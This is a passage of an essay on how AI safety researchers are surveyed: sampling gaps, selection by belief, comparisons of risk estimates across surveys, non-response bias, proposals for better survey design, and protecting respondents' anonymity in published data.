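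The older surveys also predate much of the field's growth. If the two totals are roughly right, at least 700 of the 1,100 positions in 2025 did not exist in 2022. The largest employer on the technical list is the UK's AI Security Institute, and the largest on the non-technical list is the European AI Office. Each has about 50 people and opened in 2023 or later, so even a perfect sample from 2020 would not include either one.

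### Selection by belief

People usually choose to work in AI safety deliberately, so their views on risk may differ from those of other AI researchers. Suppose there are 10,000 AI researchers, of whom 2,000 put the risk of catastrophe at 50% and 8,000 put it at 5%, for an average of 14%. If 5% of the more worried group and 0.5% of the others move into safety, the field will have 140 members, 100 from the first group and 40 from the second. Their average estimate will be 37%, even though nobody has changed their mind. A survey that all 140 answered honestly would be accurate for safety researchers, but its average would be far above the 14% for AI researchers as a whole.

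Broader surveys of AI researchers help show how large this effect is, although their questions differ. AI Impacts ran its conference survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 answers and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers by a team at University College London (UCL). *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) covers a survey of people who work on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field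 emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of conference papers, and 111 answered.

| Survey | Respondents to the question | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues, 2020 | Safety and governance researchers | Probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI | Median 10%, mean 23% |
| Conjecture, April 2023 | Staff of one safety company | Probability that human inability to control AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Median 70%, mean 59% |
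| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 661 conference authors | The same, in almost the same words | Median 10%, mean 19% |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 1,321 other conference authors | Probability that future AI advances cause the same outcome | Median 5%, mean 16% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Conference authors | Probability that future AI advances cause the same outcome | Median 10%, mean 18% |
| Michael and colleagues, 2022 | 327 language researchers | Is an AI catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war plausible this century? | 36% agreed |
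| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 3,718 AI researchers | What one thing most worries you about AI? | 3% named existential risk |
| Severin Field, 2025 | 111 AI experts | Should technical AI researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 77% agreed |

The best comparison is between Conjecture's staff, whose median was 70%, and the 661 conference authors, whose median was 10%, because the two groups answered nearly identical questions only six months apart. But Conjecture is an extreme case. The broader group of safety and governance researchers surveyed in 2020 had a mean only a few points above that of conference authors in 2023, and the 2020 question covered a wider range of outcomes.

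AI Impacts also gave different respondents different questions at random, which provides evidence on wording that the direct surveys lack. In the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the mean estimate was about three points higher for the question about losing control of AI than for the question about AI advances in general. Chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The result is illogical, since anyone who dies because humans lost control of advanced AI has also died because of AI advances. Perhaps naming a particular way disaster could happen makes it easier to imagine. The same effect could have contributed to Bensinger's high figures in 2021, when he asked about AI systems that don't do what people intended, but three points would explain little of the 17-point gap between his survey and the one from 2020.

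The 3% from the UCL survey and AI Impacts' results can both be right. In December 2024, 51% of conference authors gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a comparable loss of power. The UCL question allowed only one main worry, and a researcher who sees a 10% chance of extinction at some point in the future might still worry most about the false information she sees every day.

The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. A table by Karanam, a team member, lists "alignment and control" as a separate category, with 4.0%. Including it would raise the figure to at most about 7%. Nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. Some of these people may have been thinking of AI-designed biological weapons, which Clarke and colleagues would have counted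 as an existential risk.

The same group can look worried or relaxed depending on which survey result is quoted. Among Severin Field's respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that these risks are generally overstated. If everyone rated both statements, at least 20% must have agreed with both.

### Do people worry because they know more?

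To find out why experts disagree, Severin Field asked them how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety. One was *instrumental convergence*, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. According to the abstract, only 21% of respondents had heard of it, but that can't be right, because 37% in the results knew at least a little about it. The 21% seems to be the share who knew it fairly well or better.

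The least worried respondents knew the least about such ideas, which *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* treats as a sign that ignorance of safety research lowers people's estimates of risk. The same correlation would appear if people who already worried about AI had then read about it. Most of the terms are also the vocabulary of one research community, so an engineer could fear losing control of AI systems without having met the phrase "coherent extrapolated volition", which 77% of respondents had either never heard of or knew only by name.

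The survey found large differences between safety researchers and other respondents. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers' average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. But only ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of them came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which Severin Field also belonged to. All nine of the group's published averages are multiples of one seventh, so only seven of the ten seem to have rated the statements.

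### How AI Impacts looked for missing people

No direct survey has checked for non-response bias as thoroughly as AI Impacts did in its 2023 survey. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people's level of worry about extinction would not affect whether they took part. To test whether payment raised the response rate, AI Impacts offered $50 to a random 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%. Many more people in the paid group responded, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone.

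The group then looked up public information on 369 people who had answered and 589 who had not. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to answer. This fits what Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suspected when she ignored her invitation. She told Scientific American that such surveys attract junior people, who get less email, and people keen to make themselves heard. She also objected that the list of conferences left out the leading ones on AI and ethics.

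Nobody has checked whether women in alignment research are as reluctant to answer surveys as women at AI conferences. If they are, the 10% share of women in AE Studio's sample would correspond to about 15% in the field. That five-point error would be as large as the margin of error from random sampling.

In the AI Impacts survey, citation counts had no significant effect on when people expected AI to outperform humans at every task, so the shortage of highly cited researchers probably did not distort that estimate much. Women generally gave less extreme forecasts in both directions, but the list included too few of them for this to affect the results much.

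AI Impacts acknowledges in its *FAQ* that safety researchers are probably more likely to respond. Some knew about the survey and were enthusiastic about it, and a few wrote to make sure their colleagues had been invited. To see whether such people had raised the risk estimates, AI Impacts looked only at respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median for the risk of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample, which is good evidence that the 5% median was not due to committed safety researchers. This check wouldn't work for a direct survey of safety researchers, because nearly everyone invited thinks about the subject for a living.

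Comparing respondents with public data also has limits. It can show that too few women answered, but not that too few uninterested people did. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that unconcerned researchers had never opened the questionnaire. The comparison would miss this, because two equally senior men at the same university could differ in how concerned they are.

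AI Impacts compares its methods favourably with those of the UCL survey, which had a response rate of 4% and apparently excluded 20% of completed questionnaires. The comparison is less favourable to AI Impacts since its latest round, in which the response rate fell to 10% and the group removed 23% of the answers it received.

### A better survey

Better evidence would begin with a list of the people in the field. An organiser could decide how much safety work makes someone a member, then combine the names of lab staff, people who have published safety papers, grant recipients and former trainees. She could use the overlap between these lists to estimate how many people she had missed. If one list has 100 names, another has 50 and 20 names are on both, the first list includes 40% of the people on the second. If it also includes 40% of the whole field, the field has about 250 members. This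 works only if the lists are independent. Well-known researchers tend to be on every list, so the true number would probably be higher.

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours once ran a "census" of people who wanted to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, including those who already worked on them. In practice it was a recruitment register. People gave their name, email address and a CV or LinkedIn profile, and 80,000 Hours passed the details to over 100 potential employers and co-founders. Students with no experience therefore had more reason to sign up than people who were happy in their jobs. The register could help a survey organiser find people for a list, with their permission, but the number of women or thirty-year-olds on it reflects who is looking for work more than who works in the field.

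With a list, the organiser could invite everyone or draw a random sample. Paying a smaller sample more may be a better use of the money. Five hundred answers at a response rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about four points and worst-case bounds 20 points apart. AI Impacts mentions spending about $100,000 on payments to respondents, which would come to about $90 for each of the 1,100 full-time equivalents in the 2025 count.

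Every survey should ask the same few demographic questions: age group, gender, country of work, country of upbringing or first degree, education, years in safety, hours a week, employer type and kind of work. Surveys should ask where people studied because it can predict what they think. In the AI Impacts survey, respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task 11 years earlier than the others did. No direct survey has published anything comparable. Gender can also matter in ways that are hard to foresee. In Michael and colleagues' survey of language researchers, 46% of women found a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war plausible, compared with 36% of all respondents.

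Some people will still not answer, and the organiser should follow up with a random sample of them. Suppose half of the people she invited respond, and 10% of those are women. She picks 50 non-respondents at random, offers each a generous fee for a two-minute call, and finds that 20% of those who accept are women. She would then estimate that 15% of everyone she invited are women. Reweighting, like that used to reduce MIRI's influence on Bensinger's results, can correct only for imbalances that somebody has measured, and the organiser could use these calls to measure more of them.

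Repeating the survey with some of the same people would show whether people had changed their minds or only the field's membership had changed. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) did this for AI researchers in general in *Forecasting AI Progress*. In 2019 they recontacted people who had answered the 2016 AI Impacts survey, and they believed they were the first to do so for a forecasting survey about AI. Asking the same people twice also reduces chance error. If the correlation between a person's earlier and later answers is 0.8, the margin of error for the average change is less than half what it would be with two separate samples of the same size.

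### Open data and small groups

Outsiders can check some surveys much more easily than others.

| Survey | What outsiders can obtain |
|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues, 2020 | A public summary; full results on request, with a reason |
| Bensinger, 2021 | Individual answers without names |
| Rethink Priorities, 2022 | A folder with a summary, subject to rules on sharing |
| GovAI, 2023 | Average ratings for each practice and group; totals for gender and sector |
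| AE Studio, 2024 | Anonymised individual answers and the code for its analysis tool |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Anonymised data and the full questionnaire |

AI Impacts also preregistered its analysis plan, which makes it harder to search the data for a striking result and present it as what the survey was designed to find. AE Studio's openness let a reader compare the views of published and unpublished respondents, which isn't possible with the public summary of the 2020 survey.

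GovAI published only summary figures so that nobody could identify its respondents, and AE Studio's sample also contains very small groups. If women were as likely as men to lead organisations, the sample would include only about two female leaders. Even if that number were hidden, readers could work it out from a table that gave the total number of leaders and the number who were men.

Survey organisers could publish ages in broad bands, leave out employers and report no group with fewer than ten people. They could also release the demographic answers in a separate file that nobody can link to the opinions, and let a trusted institution hold the complete data and run calculations for outside researchers. Those researchers could then learn whether women or newcomers hold different views without seeing anyone's answers, as long as the institution refused requests about very small groups.
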